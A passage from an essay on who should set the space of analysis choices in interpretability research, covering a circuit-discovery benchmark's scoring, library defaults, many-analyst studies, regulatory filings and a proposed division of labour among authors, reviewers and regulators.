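- **Models:** four public language models, from GPT-2 small to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a model that they trained to contain a known IOI circuit.
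- **Tasks:** IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.
- **Counterfactual inputs:** a fixed set of changed prompts for each original prompt.
- **Metrics:** faithfulness based on the logit difference, normalised so that the full model scores 1.

If two discovery methods get different scores under these conditions, the methods are probably the reason. This is an improvement for a field where researchers used to choose their own tests.

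The benchmark also handles two awkward choices well. Researchers use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the full model, and Mueller and colleagues report these as separate scores. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 does better than the full model, so it gains on the first score and loses 0.2 on the second. They also don't make anyone pick a circuit size. They measure faithfulness, *f*, at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculate the area under the curve:

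performance score = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*, where *k* is the proportion of connections in the circuit

This removes the choice of threshold, but it introduces weights on circuit sizes. The small circuits that a person could hope to understand get little weight. Circuits with 1% or fewer of the connections make up only about 1% of the area, while the range from 20% to 100% makes up 80%. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 2%, and were perfect from 5% upwards, would score 0.97, compared with 1.00 for a perfect method.

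The benchmark also hides variation in the choices it holds fixed. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual input and the metric largely define the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name in an IOI prompt with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. A method that ranks first with this counterfactual might rank third with another kind, and the leaderboard wouldn't show the difference. The rankings in SAEBench changed with the measure, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

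Fixing one specification is therefore sensible for comparing methods, but someone who wants to know how far a claim about a model depends on the analysis needs the variation that the benchmark removes. A good compromise would be for every circuit paper to report the benchmark's specification as a common reference point, alongside a space that suits its own claim. The reference would need regular updates, because all four public models date from 2024 or earlier and the benchmark paper says that any selection will be incomplete.

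### Defaults that nobody had to defend

Software libraries can set the space without anyone intending it. An analyst who keeps a default setting uses whatever the developer chose, perhaps for convenience. Everyone who compares the Gemma Scope dictionaries likewise inherits their shared random seed, and most of Mahale's options came from a single library.

Defaults can also become precedents. If 30 papers use a library's default ablation, later authors can cite them to argue that the ablation is reasonable, even though the papers' agreement is weak evidence that the result would hold under a different one.

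Developers could reduce the problem with little effort. A library could require users to choose an ablation and a metric before it runs, and could save every setting with the result. Beginners would probably copy the choices from the tutorial, so the documentation should also explain which claims those choices suit.

### Independent analysts and AI agents

In a many-analyst study, several teams analyse the same data separately. Short and colleagues describe how researchers use this approach to build a multiverse. Each expert or team submits one preferred pipeline, and the submitted pipelines make up the space. A group of experts can instead discuss the options and agree on a list, which takes fewer resources.

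One advantage of separate submissions is that no single person with a stake in the result controls the list of options. Each pipeline is also a combination that somebody would use, unlike most combinations in a grid. And the submissions show roughly how popular each option is, which anyone critiquing current practice needs to know.

A modest number of teams can still miss rare options. If 10% of analysts would use an option, ten teams have a 35% chance of missing it, and 29 teams (as in the football study) have a 5% chance. If only 3% would use it, 29 teams have a 41% chance of missing it. Some rare options may be bad, but others may be rare only because they are new, as optimal ablation once was.

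The teams may also answer different questions, as the football teams did. Rohrer and colleagues consider this a finding in its own right if the aim is to document how researchers approach the data. It is a defect if the aim is to answer a particular question, so organisers with that aim should give every team the same written estimand and ask each one to explain what its analysis estimates.

Jessica Hullman argues that agreeing on a multiverse is no easier than agreeing on a single analysis. That difficulty would remain even if AI agents could vary a paper's decisions with less time and money than it takes to recruit teams.

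When multiverses are easy to run, more people can take part in setting the space. Twenge and colleagues had to redo a large study to show what results a different space would give, and a reviewer with an agent could soon do something similar for an ordinary submission. Authors could also generate many spaces and publish the one with the most flattering results. Hullman wonders whether routine checks of this kind would filter out innovative work in favour of safe, incremental results.

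Agents are a poor substitute for independent analysts in that copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same habits. Even if each worked alone, a hundred copies that agree could just be adding near-duplicates to the space.

### When the party that files the evidence declares the space

The conflict of interest is most serious when a company submits evidence to a regulator. Under Mahale's filing rule, the provider of an AI system would list the defensible options itself and then show that enough specifications agree.

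Suppose six of ten families of methods support the provider's statement, and the rule requires 80% agreement. The statement fails if all ten families are included. If the provider leaves out three of the four that disagree, the statement passes, because six of the remaining seven (86%) support it. The provider could give a respectable reason for each omission, for example that one method is slow and another is rarely used on large models. Preregistration wouldn't prevent this, because the provider could run all ten privately before registering seven.

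The law doesn't specify which analysis choices are reasonable. Lan and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires enough transparency for organisations that deploy a high-risk system to interpret its output, but that the required level is unclear, according to accompanying guidance. They also describe a more useful precedent from American consumer finance. By early 2025, examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were using open-source tools to look for less discriminatory alternatives to lenders' models, and they didn't limit themselves to the alternatives that a lender had offered.

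An AI regulator could do the same with specifications. It would only need the right to add to the space, not responsibility for drawing up all of it. It could keep some additions secret until the provider had filed, much as Mueller and colleagues keep one of their test sets private, so that the provider couldn't tune its statement to a known list. For fairness, the provider would need a chance afterwards to argue that a secret specification answers a different question.

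Regulators may lack the staff to do this well and would probably hire outside analysts. If the provider chose and paid those analysts, much of the original conflict of interest would return, so the regulator should choose them even if the provider pays.

### A division of labour

| Who sets the space | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Cost | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the data and the question best | High, since they may have a result to defend | Low | Fast before publication, rare afterwards |
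| Peer reviewers | Depends on whom the editor finds | Moderate, since they may be rivals or allies | Low | Stops at publication |
| Later critics | Often high | Moderate, since an overturned result makes a better paper | Moderate, and falling with AI agents | Months or years |
| Benchmark builders | High for the tasks they choose | Low for any particular claim | High to build, low to use | Slow, because changes break old comparisons |
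| Library developers | High for the software, not for every use of it | Low | Very low | Fast, but users may not notice |
| Independent analysts | Broad | Low if the author or provider doesn't choose them | High | Slow |
| Regulators | Often limited | Low | High | Slow |

Each option in the table has different weaknesses, so it makes sense to split the job. The authors should write down the question and the first list of analysis choices, with their reasons for leaving any out, because nobody else can judge a choice without knowing what it is supposed to estimate. Then, before anyone runs the analysis, a reviewer who doubts the expected conclusion should be able to add specifications.

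If the authors object that an added analysis answers a different question, they should still run it and report it separately. In the technology dispute, one paper could have reported the results for general screen use alongside those for girls' use of social media. Readers would still have disagreed about which result should guide policy, but they wouldn't have had to compare two rival papers to work out why the numbers differed.

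Benchmarks can provide the common reference specification and models with known circuits, and guidelines can provide a record of known mistakes, but neither should be the final authority on what a particular study leaves out. Independent analysts are expensive, so they are best reserved for disputes this process doesn't resolve and for evidence that a regulator will rely on. The regulator should decide who may add specifications, how much agreement is enough and how to count analyses that fail.

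An extra round of review before the analysis is a heavy burden for a small interpretability paper, and how much is required should depend on the stakes. An exploratory blog post needs little more than a clear question and a record of its settings. A hostile reviewer could also add weak specifications to make a sound result look fragile. Requiring a written reason for each addition would help, but an editor would sometimes have to settle disputes, and editors can be wrong. Authors could still narrow the question to keep awkward specifications out of the main space.

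The most serious objection is that people often can't list the right analyses in advance. Stander and colleagues noticed the coset pattern only after looking closely at the activations of individual neurons. The method of turning an explanation into a guarantee of accuracy dates from 2024, so the first two papers on the shuffling network couldn't have preregistered it, and no reviewer could have asked for it. Authors and reviewers can agree on a space for a confirmatory test, but later critics need to be able to add to it, which requires the original code, data and individual results.
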